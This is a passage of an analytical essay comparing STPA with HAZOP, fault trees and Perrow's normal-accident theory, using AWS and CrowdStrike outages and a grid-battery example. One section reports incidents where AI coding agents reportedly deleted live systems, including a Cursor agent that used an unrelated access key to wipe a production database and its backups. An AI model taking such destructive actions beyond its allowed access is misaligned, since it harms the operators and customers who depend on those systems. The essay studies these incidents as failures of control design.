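| 2:20 p.m. | The outage ends for most services |

AWS rents out virtual machines that run on its physical servers. The program that manages those servers needs a current lease on a server before it can start a new virtual machine there. Renewing a lease depends on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was down during the night. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all and could not keep up.

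Suppose 60,000 servers need a lease, the manager handles 1,000 requests a minute, and a request expires after ten minutes. After the first ten minutes, every request it reaches has already expired and has to go back to the end of the queue. The manager works at full speed and makes no progress. With a limit on the queue of:

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 requests

each one would succeed before it expired. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. AWS has since promised to test this kind of recovery and to limit work according to queue length in the systems that distribute network settings.

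The backlog of settings then caused a problem with load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines and stop using any that fail a test. New machines joined before their network settings arrived, so they failed the test although nothing was wrong with them, and some applications were left with too little capacity. The unsafe control action is "the load balancer removes a machine whose settings have not yet arrived". AWS's remedy is to limit how much capacity a balancer can remove in such a case. Examining the control loop also suggests that the balancer needs better feedback, because a failed test could mean either a faulty machine or missing settings, and the balancer could not tell which. It should wait for confirmation that the settings have arrived before it starts testing.

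The outage also disrupted internal tools that engineers needed for the rest of the recovery, until the temporary fixes at 1:15 a.m. repaired them. Customers could not open support cases until 2:40 a.m. AWS had moved its support centre to another region, as planned, but a program that supplies account information returned invalid responses, which led the centre to lock out legitimate users. The centre's designers had planned for the program to return nothing, but not for it to return invalid responses. In control terms, AWS lost a channel of feedback from customers and some of its means of acting at the same time. A sensible constraint is that repair tools and support channels must not depend on the service they help to restore. AWS promised to look for ways to recover faster but did not announce this constraint.

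### Outages in which an AI agent may have given the command

No learned controller caused either outage. Press reports in 2026 described several incidents at Amazon and elsewhere that involved AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out tasks with little supervision.

The best-known report concerns an AWS interruption in mid-December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Four unnamed people told the newspaper that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that the agent had the same permissions as its operator and that the engineers had skipped the usual approval by a second person.

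Amazon replied that a misconfigured role caused the incident and could have done so with any tool or by hand. It said the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. The newspaper also reported a second incident, which AWS denied. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Amazon confirms the interruption, but it told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. It has not confirmed that the agent decided to delete anything, so this is not an established case of an agent causing an outage. Whether the cause was "user error" or "AI error" matters less for prevention. If the newspaper is right, somebody gave an agent a role that could delete a live system without a second person's approval, which is an unsafe control action one level above the agent.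 Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, but The Stack points out that the company did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

AI played a different role in one of a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon says that an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none of the other outages involved AI tools. Here a person gave the command and the AI supplied the feedback. The remedy is similar to the one for grid controllers that rely on old readings. The advice should show the date of the page it came from. Amazon also admits that its systems let the mistake spread further than it should have, which suggests that the engineer's command lacked a limit too.

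The strongest candidate for a harmful command from an agent is a much smaller outage at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, says that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports his account that the agent found an unrelated access key and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds. The volume held the live customer database and the latest backups, and the newest copy elsewhere was three months old. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

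Most of this comes from Crane, who had an interest in blaming his suppliers, and other developers suggested that his own company's mistakes might have contributed. His account nevertheless fits the control loop closely:

| Part of the loop | What Crane describes | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The agent guessed that deleting the volume would solve the login problem | A person approves every deletion |
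| Feedback | The agent did not check what the volume contained | Railway shows whether a volume holds live data before deleting it |
| Path of the command | One key carried the authority to delete, with no request for confirmation | Keys for test work cannot change live systems |
| Controlled process | The backups were in the same volume | Backups are somewhere the same key cannot reach |

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but these were part of the agent's input and worked only if the agent followed them. Three of the four constraints in the table would work even if the agent ignored every instruction. The fourth, the approval rule, would do so only if Railway enforced it.

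### What outsiders cannot learn from the reports

AWS promises that its public summaries of major outages will cover the scope, the contributing factors and the actions it has taken. A CAST investigator also needs to know why each person's decisions seemed right at the time, and the companies' reports contain little about this. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to trace the fault to DNS, but the summary does not describe what they saw on their screens or what they suspected first. It also does not explain why the first Enactor was delayed for so long.

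CrowdStrike explains why it trusted the July patterns, but readers cannot tell whether any engineer had proposed releasing patterns in stages before July 2024. The company already released new sensor versions in stages, so it knew the technique. If somebody had proposed using it for patterns and a manager had refused because of the delay, the most important recommendation would concern how CrowdStrike weighs speed against outages.

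Others fill such gaps with guesses. The Pragmatic Engineer notes that the AWS summary doesn't explain why the recovery took so long, and that The Register blamed the departure of experienced staff. That could explain why the server manager had no recovery procedure, but so could the overload never having happened before. Only the people who worked on the recovery that night could say which explanation is right.

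There is more evidence of pressure on staff at Amazon, but it is indirect. The Financial Times reported a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, repeats the newspaper's finding that an internal document on the March outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. She also cites a CNBC report that a senior manager had told staff the company's safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Amazon disputes much of this coverage. Even if all of it is accurate, it does not show that the target influenced the engineer who was using Kiro in December, so an investigator would have to ask the engineer.

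Asking an agent what happened is less useful than asking an engineer. The PocketOS agent produced a long confession listing the rules it had broken, but a language model writes such an explanation when asked, so the text is not a record of what led to the command. A log of the agent's instructions, the files it read and the commands it issued would be much better evidence, and in some ways better than an engineer's memory. Amazon wrote an internal review of the December interruption, according to the Financial Times, but its public reply was about 250 words long and contained no log.

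## How well STPA performs against older methods

Finding the missing constraint in an outage report is easy because the outage has already shown where to look. In a fairer test, analysts would use STPA on a system with a hidden flaw, and their findings would be compared with those of a team using an older method. Such tests are rare. Leveson says published comparisons with HAZOP often compare an expert HAZOP team with STPA beginners on a very simple system. Those conditions probably do put STPA at a disadvantage, but the method's supporters can also use them to excuse any poor result.

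### Four questions about one battery

The methods engineers most often compare with STPA include fault tree analysis, FMEA and HAZOP. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

| Method | What analysts ask | A typical finding for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can each component fail, and what follows? | The transformer's meter sticks at a low reading |
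| HAZOP | How could conditions deviate from what the designers intended? | The battery supplies less power than intended at six o'clock |
| Fault tree | Which events together cause this accident? | Demand passes 4 MW and the battery supplies nothing |
| STPA | When would each command be dangerous? | The program sells the evening's energy in the afternoon |

A good HAZOP team could also find the afternoon sale. After recording "less power than intended", the team would look for causes, and somebody might ask why a working battery would be empty, although HAZOP does not direct anyone to that question.

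Fault trees have the advantage of producing a probability. If the battery breaks down on one winter evening in 1,000 and the order to discharge gets lost on two in 1,000, the calculated rate of overloads is about three evenings in 1,000. But if the program also sells the reserve on one evening in 20, that adds 50 in 1,000, and the true figure is about 18 times the calculated one. An analyst who thinks of the sale can add it to the tree, but one who looks only for failures will leave it out because the sale isn't a failure.

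### A blind test at a fertiliser plant

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. MIT lists it as a blind study. Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so the study is not independent of the method's developers.

The system removes carbon dioxide from gas at a fertiliser plant, under both automatic and human control. Before the plant started up, a HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience examined the system, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, procedures and conditions such as "no flow".

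A hydrogen fire later broke out. The design did not require the valve supplying seal gas to close whenever the methanator, a reactor that removes the last carbon oxides from the gas, shut down automatically, and the HAZOP had not identified this requirement. A separate STPA team then analysed the system using only information from before start-up and without hearing about the fire. It anticipated the causes and corrective actions that the plant had discovered after the fire.

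Here the design's intention was incomplete, so the plant could catch fire while operating as designed. In STPA, "the automation does not close the seal gas valve when the methanator trips" is an ordinary entry in step 3. Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve, but the HAZOP team gave too little attention to missing automation logic, operators' assumptions about the automation, and conflicts between automatic and manual commands.

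The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well, although it could ask questions. Leveson's account gives no total for the STPA recommendations, so readers cannot tell how many the plant's engineers would have had to work through to reach the important one. The HAZOP was also routine project work, while the STPA was part of a study, and analysts given a plant that is already running may suspect that something has gone wrong there.

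### Trials by regulators

*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Fifty-nine staff members, from summer hires to people with more than 20 years' experience, attended seminars and workshops. In the workshops, organisers assigned them at random to groups of two to eight and described two real nuclear systems. Both contained flaws that professional teams had overlooked and that had led to real events, but the participants learned this only after handing in their results. Every group found real flaws, and groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

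All the survey respondents expected STPA to produce new insights into nuclear systems. They were less confident about judging an STPA done by somebody else. They were most concerned about a company seeking approval for a digital safety system without a backup of a different design, on the grounds that STPA has found every significant hazard. The staff said they did not understand what determines the quality of an analysis and had no criteria for the analysts' competence. Gutierrez, Cook and colleagues, also at the NRC, are similarly careful in a presentation, writing that STPA "promises to fill gaps" left by traditional techniques.

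*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a similar trial in aviation. About 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and experts from NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already passed standard assessments. They heard what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after they had done the analysis. They, too, found flaws that professional teams had missed.

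More than two-thirds of those answering each survey question agreed on the answer, generally in STPA's favour. Most believed that STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but those problems were already well known by then. The respondents had also made time to study the method. Thomas wrote the reports on both trials, the second with Van Houdt, who was one of the FAA project's sponsors. Neither trial had a control group that analysed the same systems for the same number of hours using fault trees or FMEA.

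The aviation participants also raised a problem that would affect utilities. A company that finds new weaknesses with STPA has little reason to show them to a regulator that has not adopted the method, because doing so would probably lead to more scrutiny and a longer approval. One remedy is for regulators to learn the method. ICAO's safety management panel has issued guidance for safety experts, *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024).

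### How the choice of systems favours STPA

All three tests used systems in which a standard method had already missed something. Suppose a plant has 100 flaws, and HAZOP and STPA each find 80 of them, independently of each other. HAZOP misses 20, and STPA finds 80% of those:

20 × 80% = 16

Suppose HAZOP and STPA each find 80 flaws, including 16 that the other misses. A study that looks only at the flaws HAZOP missed would credit STPA with 16 and HAZOP with none, although the two methods are equally good. A study of the flaws STPA missed would give the opposite result. Used together, the methods would find 96 flaws.

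The real tests show that STPA finds some dangerous flaws that competent teams using other methods overlook, but they cannot show how often it misses flaws that those teams would catch. To measure that, researchers would have to choose incidents regardless of what the original analysis had found.

The research institute EPRI compared FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA for digital control systems in nuclear plants. Thomas and colleagues cite its work, which was independent of STPA's developers, as evidence that STPA can be more effective than FMEA and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes. EPRI also concluded that no single method was adequate for digital hazards. Sandia National Laboratories responded by combining STPA with fault trees in a process called HAZCADS.

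### Whether two teams would agree

If two competent teams analyse the same system and produce very different lists of findings, a utility cannot rely on either list alone. The NRC trial's results are encouraging for larger groups, but Thomas and colleagues give no figure for how much the groups' findings overlapped.

An organisation could measure this by having two teams work separately. Say each team finds 30 unsafe control actions for the battery, and 20 of them are the same. Together they have found 40. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula gives a rough total here:

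30 × 30 ÷ 20 = 45

About five unsafe control actions are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every unsafe control action is equally easy to find. Teams with the same instructor tend to overlook the same ones, which would make the true number higher. The teams also need to agree on what counts as a command.

STPA has no rule for when to stop, but this estimate could supply part of one. The organisation has some reason to stop if the second team adds almost nothing, while a third team may be worth the cost if the second adds ten entries.

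### Probabilities and priorities

STPA produces no probabilities, so a network operator that accepts one overload in 2,000 winter evenings cannot use it to check whether the network meets that target. Leveson responds by defining risk as the strength of the controls. One of the aviation participants went further and called it misleading to put a number on human performance.

NRC staff took a middle view. Nuclear regulators use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are. The staff observed that it usually represents a plant's typical state and models software very simply, whereas STPA can cover unusual conditions and software behaviour. They also pointed out that probabilistic assessments have found design problems, so STPA is not the only method that can. In NEI 20-07, the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, uses both methods to look for ways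 to control design faults that could disable several safety systems at once.

Managers also need to decide what to fix first. An ordinary risk matrix ranks scenarios by severity and likelihood. An STPA-informed risk matrix can keep severity but replace likelihood with the strength of the controls. For the battery, three scenarios that all end in a blackout might look like this:

| Scenario | Existing control | Strength |
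|---|---|---|
| The program tries to sell the evening's energy | The monitor blocks the sale | Strong |
| The forecast misses a cold evening | Staff can switch to the fixed 5 MW if they notice | Weak |
| An engineer leaves the battery in maintenance mode | None | None |

Maintenance mode comes first in this ranking. The approach suits learned controllers, because nobody can say how often a version released last week will try to sell the reserve. But it can also send money to the wrong place. Suppose the forecast misses 20 cold evenings each winter and staff overlook one in 20 of them:

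20 × 1/20 = 1 blackout a winter

If an engineer leaves the battery in maintenance mode on one cold evening in 50 winters, that causes only 0.02 blackouts a winter. The matrix ranks this scenario first, although the other causes 50 times as many blackouts. Operators that have good records of how often something happens should use them.

### Long lists, diagrams and cost

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, objects that the number of unsafe control actions grows quickly as a system gains commands, modes and interactions, which makes the analysis expensive and its results hard to rank. Ten controllers with five commands each, and four types of unsafe control action, give:

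10 × 5 × 4 = 200 entries

With six contexts for each, the list reaches 1,200. The HAZOP also produced a long list, with 436 actions. STPA analysts can shorten their lists by starting with a coarse diagram. One NRC participant thought that working at this level would find a fault much faster than searching through logic diagrams and maintenance procedures. But beginners used to technical detail found it hard to stay at that level.

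Harel proposes that engineers define a small number of operating scenarios and check, while the system runs, that every part is working in the same one. He illustrates the danger with a 2001 accident near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in which a GPS unit reset after a battery change and gave its own position instead of the target's. On the local network, the scenarios might be "winter peak", "ordinary day" and "maintenance", and the system would allow only cautious commands if it could not tell which one applied. This check would catch a network battery in maintenance mode on a cold evening. Harel acknowledges that his extension makes the analysis more complex, so it does not address the complaint about cost.

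An STPA's findings also depend on its diagram of the control structure. A team that leaves the program's supplier out of the battery's control structure will probably miss the update trained only on summer data. The usual remedies are a team with varied backgrounds and an experienced facilitator. Thomas and Van Houdt say that facilitators typically need years of experience leading large STPA projects, and few utilities are likely to employ such a person.

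The evidence on cost is mixed. The fertiliser study and Google's own figures both suggest that a trained team can work quickly, but neither includes the cost of training. Thomas and colleagues contrast the NRC's short seminars with an 80-hour course. According to Leveson, studies in other industries have found STPA cheaper than standard techniques, especially after some practice, though she wants more cost comparisons with HAZOP.

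The aviation participants, who consider today's required methods burdensome, hoped STPA would help reduce costs. They suggested that engineers might build only the monitors to the strictest software standard, build most of the rest to a lower one, and examine the whole system with STPA. They thought this could be safer than building every critical part to the strictest standard. Nobody tested the idea in the trial, but it resembles the argument for putting a simple monitor on the battery.

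### Language models as assistants

Several steps of STPA involve going through a checklist, which a language model can do quickly. Qi and colleagues tried ChatGPT on automatic emergency braking and on a system that adjusts customers' electricity demand, using published analyses by human experts as the baseline. They compared three ways of working:

- An expert asked for a complete STPA in one request. ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed others that the human experts had found.
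- An expert asked for each step in turn without checking the answers. ChatGPT found everything in the baseline and more.
- Experts checked each answer and used it to write the next question. This gave the most complete results, but it took the most time and skill.

The baseline for the braking system was easy to beat. One of its entries is "Braking too long or too short causes a hazard", which lacks the context the handbook requires. Finding more than this baseline contains does not show that ChatGPT would match a well-trained team. In the third arrangement, the experts did much of the work.

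Qi and colleagues also tested how the wording of the request affected ChatGPT's answers for 38 commands from the electricity system. When the request spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action, the share of correct answers was about nine percentage points higher than with a plain question. But it produced an average of 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general request that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. For a hazard analysis, the longer list from the general request is probably better as long as an expert checks it, because rejecting a wrong entry takes a few minutes, while missing a correct one could lead to an overload. The experts' judgement of which answers were correct is partly subjective, although two independent teams checked the results.

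*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* shows how quickly a language model can lengthen a list of hazards. For an app that recommends hiking trails, OpenAI's GPT-4o helped identify 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50 under human supervision, and the researchers designed controls for three of them.

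Some of the listed hazards were useful, such as recommending trails in dangerous conditions. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, describe a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. The list of fifty is also far longer than the seven to ten hazards that Leveson and Thomas suggest. The model produced the list with little effort, but people still had to choose which hazards mattered. The paper is a proposal with one worked example and does not compare the results with an expert's.

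Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. A language model could also act as the second team in the overlap test. However, a model trained on many published STPAs may miss the same hazards they do. Its training data may also include the accident report that a blind test is meant to hide, so researchers would need unpublished incidents.

### Comparisons and learned controllers

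None of these comparisons reports testing a learned controller. The DeepSTPA study included one, but it compared only two versions of STPA. The analysis of the neural-network aircraft comes closest, but no second team analyzed the aircraft using HAZOP or FMEA.

Researchers could run a fair test based on the battery example by building a simulated network and planting several flaws in it, such as a meter that sticks, a fallback that recharges at the wrong time, a reward that makes early sales profitable, and training data without long peaks. Separate teams would then analyse it with FMEA, HAZOP and STPA, working from the same documents for the same number of hours. The FMEA team would probably find the sticking meter as easily as the STPA team. The gap in the training data would be harder for every team to find, and the STPA team would probably find it only if they had drawn the supplier as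 a controller.

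## Control structures compared with complexity and coupling as guides to action

A team using normal accident theory could not take part in that test, because rating a network for complexity and coupling does not produce a list of flaws. Perrow meant the ratings to help society decide which systems to redesign, regulate or give up, the three choices he sets out at the end of *Normal Accidents*. In 2009 Leveson and colleagues argued that the ratings are a poor basis even for those decisions. They accept the two properties but object to how Perrow applied them and to his conclusion that accidents in some industries are inevitable.

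### The case against Perrow's chart

Perrow rated whole industries for complexity and coupling, although designs within an industry differ. He rated space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. Leveson and colleagues suspect he generalised from American nuclear power, where plants have historically shared one basic design. They would rate each design by its own features.

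They also compare the chart with accident records. Commercial aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner, yet aircraft rarely crash, and nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years. Mining has a low rating and a terrible safety record. They say manufacturing also has a low rating although refineries and chemical plants have many accidents, but this example fails because Perrow gave chemical plants their own place in the dangerous corner. Mining is weak evidence against him because he expects linear industries to have plenty of preventable component failures. The aircraft and the weapons are harder for him to explain.

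In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow himself admits that he may have inferred some ratings from a rough idea of how often each system had accidents, and that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity". If he rated air traffic control as fairly simple because it had few accidents, its good record cannot confirm the rating. He suggested testing the scheme on systems he had not examined, with more rigorous concepts.

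Leveson and colleagues also object that the chart omits the type of hazard. A bakery transforms materials, which Perrow lists as a feature of risky systems, and he explains its safety by calling its interactions linear. They reply that a bakery would be safe from large explosions however complex it was, because it handles nothing that could cause one. This is a fair criticism of the chart but less fair as a criticism of his policy, because he considered the possible harm separately when deciding which systems to abandon. According to a 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, he gave particular weight to bystanders and future generations.

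Perrow's argument that safeguards add complexity rests largely on redundancy (backup parts and extra protective devices). Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with him that redundancy can be dangerous. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But Dulac and her colleagues also rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material, remove unnecessary connections, or use plugs that fit only the right socket, and many of these measures make a system simpler.

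They go too far when they say that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Perrow also recommends redesign, and points out that jet engines are simpler than the piston engines they replaced. He notes that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control, which Leveson uses as an example of good design.

Both sides therefore agree that engineers can choose how tightly to couple a system, but they disagree about whether owners will pay for the looser design. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals with some loss of efficiency. Perrow thinks competition pushes owners away from such designs. He cites Canada's CANDU reactors, which are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. The network operator in the battery example similarly accepts tighter coupling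 if it relies on a battery because a larger transformer would cost more.

### What a good safety record can prove

The accidents that Perrow calls inevitable may also be very rare. Suppose an industry has run 50 plants for 60 years, or 3,000 plant-years, and each plant has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a system accident each year. The chance that the industry has had none is:

(1 − 1/5,000)^3,000 ≈ 55%

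We could therefore learn little from a clean record. Perrow made this argument about nuclear power in 1984, writing that more accidents like Three Mile Island had not yet had time to happen. The 1985 review cites an estimate by the US nuclear regulator of at least a 50% chance of a worse accident before 2005. No American plant had one, but that is weak evidence against the estimate, which left up to a 50% chance of no such accident.

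The same formula makes "inevitable" a weaker claim. Any system with a constant chance of an accident, including a simple dam, will eventually have one if people run it long enough. Someone deciding whether to build a plant needs to know how large that chance is, and Perrow's theory does not provide this.

Records of catastrophes also understate how often systems go badly wrong. After the Bhopal gas release, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because the other conditions at Bhopal were absent. Perrow concludes that a catastrophe happens only when many conditions coincide, such as the wrong wind, a nearby population and no warning.

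The political scientist Scott Sagan studied the US nuclear weapons system, which has one of the best safety records of all. He found that Perrow's theory explained its accidents and near misses better than the rival view that well-run organisations can avoid accidents. Leveson and colleagues reply that his cases could mean either that the country was lucky many times or that its defences worked many times. Sagan also added to Perrow's theory reasons why organisations fail to learn, including limited attention and the interests of rival groups. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that additions of this kind replace the theory instead of extending it.

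The rival view comes from research on "high reliability organisations" such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run dangerous operations with few accidents. Dulac and colleagues argue that this research supports Perrow rather than refuting him, because these systems are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, and in peacetime a carrier can delay or divert its planes. Perrow held his position in 2009. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to him, summarises it as the view that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organisation follows high-reliability practices.

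### Interactions that nobody foresees

The strongest argument for Perrow is that analysts cannot examine every combination of parts in advance. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. SINTEF gives this limit as one reason why system accidents are so hard to anticipate. STPA shortens the search by working back from hazards, but analysts still have to think of each context and each cause.

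Part of Perrow's claim is true by definition. Leveson and colleagues note that his system accidents differ from other accidents only in that nobody could anticipate how the failures would interact. If a hazard analysis reveals an interaction beforehand, any accident that interaction later causes is not a system accident. STPA can therefore never prevent a system accident in this sense, but it can reduce the number of unforeseen interactions. Neither side has measured how many remain.

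Dulac and colleagues answer that engineers can protect people without predicting every cause. A ship carries lifeboats although nobody has listed all the ways it could sink. The battery's evening reserve likewise protects the transformer whatever the program's reason for selling. But somebody still has to know which loss to prepare for, and the reserve did nothing about the voltage swings between the battery and the tap changer.

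Leveson's recent work moves somewhat closer to Perrow's position here. Perrow treated complexity and coupling as independent, whereas Leveson and colleagues say that coupling produces complexity, because parts that depend on each other have more ways to interact. In 2026 Leveson wrote that increased coupling makes it harder for engineers to predict all the interactions in today's systems. She uses this to argue for stronger analysis, while Perrow would use it to argue for fewer such systems.

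The safeguards that come out of an STPA also add parts to the system. Suppose the battery's network starts with five parts that can affect one another: the program, the battery, the transformer, the tap changer and the control room. These form 10 pairs. Adding a monitor, a second energy meter, a signature check and a fallback controller makes nine parts and 36 pairs. Some of the new pairs are dangerous, as when an expired certificate blocked the control room's order. An STPA of the safeguards can find such problems, but it requires more analysis.

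### Two sets of advice for one battery

SINTEF turns Perrow's theory into five strategies. On the battery's network they might mean:

| Strategy | Advice for the battery's network |
|---|---|
| Reduce the complexity | Replace the learned program with a fixed rule, and make one controller responsible for the voltage |
| Loosen the coupling | Install a larger transformer, or pay a big customer to use less at six o'clock |
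| Decentralise, if the complexity has to stay | Let the engineer nearest the equipment override the battery |
| Centralise, if the tight coupling has to stay | Give the control room sole command of the battery in the evening |
| Discard the system, if it could cause a catastrophe and nothing else works | Keep it, because the worst likely result is a blackout on one network |

The earlier STPA of the same network led to narrower recommendations. The program must keep a reserve for the evening peak, the control room needs to see how much energy is stored, the battery must pause between charging and discharging, and the supplier must test every new version on winter evenings.

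An engineer could start on the STPA list tomorrow. Perrow's list would need a good deal of further work, and its third and fourth rows conflict, which is the dilemma he described. But it puts the larger transformer in plain view. Customers use at most 5.5 MW and the battery can charge at 2 MW, so the transformer would never have to carry more than:

5.5 + 2 = 7.5 MW

No command from the program could overload an 8 MW transformer, so the owner would no longer need the reserve, its monitor or the meters that serve it. An STPA team could reach the same answer in step 1, but the later steps mostly concern controllers and their commands, so the team may settle for a better rule when bigger equipment would remove the need for one. The larger transformer would not change the voltage swings, because those arise along the line.

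The control approach offers a way to resolve the dilemma over who should decide. Leveson and colleagues explain that on an aircraft carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor may stop a landing. This works because there is usually little traffic around the carrier, so sending the plane around again is almost always safe. At a busy airport, stopping a landing can send one aircraft into the path of another taking off from a crossing runway.

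The person on the spot can therefore have authority to act in one direction if that leads to a safe state. On the battery's network, the monitor can refuse an afternoon sale without asking anyone, but it should not be able to stop the battery on its own during the peak, when stopping causes the overload. Steps 1 and 3 of STPA show which commands have a safe direction, whereas Perrow's chart gives one answer for the whole system.

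### The same five questions for both

| Question | Complexity and coupling | Control structure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it lead to something specific to change? | Only in outline | Yes, down to a command and a figure |
| Can engineers use it before they build? | Yes, in an hour or so | Yes, with more work |
| Could evidence show it to be wrong? | Hardly, as Perrow left it | The theory hardly, the findings yes |
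| Does it help to decide whether to build at all? | Yes, for potential catastrophes | Only indirectly |
| Does it help when the diagram is incomplete? | Somewhat | Only with causes inside the diagram |

Control structures and ratings of complexity and coupling differ less in early use than in the other respects compared here. Both need only a rough concept of the system, but a rating made at that stage can go out of date. In 2004 gas escaped from a well under Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform, while the crew were preparing the well for reuse. The planners had not thought the operation particularly complex. Once the crew lost control, they had to infer what was happening in the well from vague symptoms. They needed drilling mud to stop the gas, but a supply ship might have ignited it, and they had shut off power to the mud pumps to avoid igniting it. They regained control and nobody was hurt.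 SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling can change during operation, although Perrow maintained in 2009 that they do not depend on time. STPA diagrams also go out of date, but an engineer can see which arrow has changed.

Critics have long argued that Perrow's theory is untestable because "complex" and "tightly coupled" are too vague to measure. Hopkins also calls its concepts ill-defined. Even Perrow's own classifications of accidents can be unclear. The abstract of Perrow (2011) describes Fukushima as the kind of disaster that normal accidents lead to, but a year later he excluded it from the category of normal accidents.

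STAMP has a similar problem, since investigators can describe almost any accident afterwards as inadequate control. But an STPA can produce predictions that an engineer can check in a simulator, such as "The transformer will overload if the battery holds less than 2 MWh at six and customers use 5 MW." A blind trial can also show that an analysis missed a flaw. A utility could test Perrow's scheme in a similar way by having two engineers rate each local network before the winter, without seeing its record, and then comparing the ratings with the season's overloads.

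Perrow's work is most useful for deciding whether to build a system at all. In his 2011 abstract, he calls some complex systems "just too dangerous to exist". STPA has no rule against building such systems. Dulac and colleagues defend this omission by borrowing the term "trans-scientific" from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He applied it to questions about acceptable risk because they involve moral and political judgements that engineers can inform but not settle.

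That division of labour is reasonable, but a team that completes an STPA always has a list of improvements, and a project's backers can easily treat the list as permission to continue. An STPA report could reduce that risk by stating which hazards would remain if the strongest constraint failed, and how many people they could harm.

Abandoning a system also has consequences that the chart does not cover. If the network operator removes the battery, the hazard will occur every cold evening until somebody installs a larger transformer. The 1985 review similarly calls the treatment of economic consequences in Perrow's case against nuclear power vague and superficial.

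An STPA depends on its diagram, so a team that has not drawn the tap changer will not ask how the battery affects it. Perrow's lists of features give some protection against such omissions, because an engineer can use them without a diagram. One item, several controls that affect each other, might prompt somebody to ask what else on the battery's line responds to voltage. Perrow's remedy also works against causes that nobody has thought of, because spare capacity in the transformer protects it from new heat pumps, false forecasts and faulty meters. However, he cannot give a figure for how much spare capacity is enough.

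Later writers have kept parts of both positions. In *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Le Coze (2015) finds the message of Perrow's book as compelling as ever but considers its focus on technology too narrow to explain accidents that are also social. SINTEF reports that researchers in resilience engineering, who study how organisations adapt to surprises, adopted many of Perrow's ideas but are more optimistic than he was about controlling complex, tightly coupled systems.

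### What a learned controller changes

A learned controller moves a system towards the combination of complex interactions and tight coupling that Perrow considered most dangerous. He lists "limited understanding" as a feature of complex systems, and nobody can read the rule inside a trained network. Retraining can also replace that rule every month, so what staff learned about the old version may no longer apply. A program rewarded for income may find interactions its designers did not know about, as when one learned to push up the voltage to earn a payment. Learned controllers also weaken the step of STPA in which analysts explain why a controller would give a dangerous command.

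His conclusion does not follow, however, because loose coupling can offset the lack of understanding. The same unreadable program endangers a 4 MW transformer but not an 8 MW one. The danger depends on whether someone or something outside the program has time to correct it, and engineers can calculate that time.

Suppose the program starts selling a full battery at 2 MW at 4:06. Before six o'clock the transformer has 1 MW to spare for recharging. If staff stop the sale at 5:24, after 1.3 hours, the battery holds:

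4 − 2 × 1.3 = 1.4 MWh

Recharging at 1 MW for the remaining 0.6 hours brings the battery back to the 2 MWh needed for the evening. The staff therefore have 78 minutes to notice and act, which is ample time, but only if their display shows the stored energy. When the battery switches suddenly from charging to discharging, the voltage at the far end of the line breaks its limit within seconds. That is too fast for a person to step in, so only an automatic limit can prevent it.

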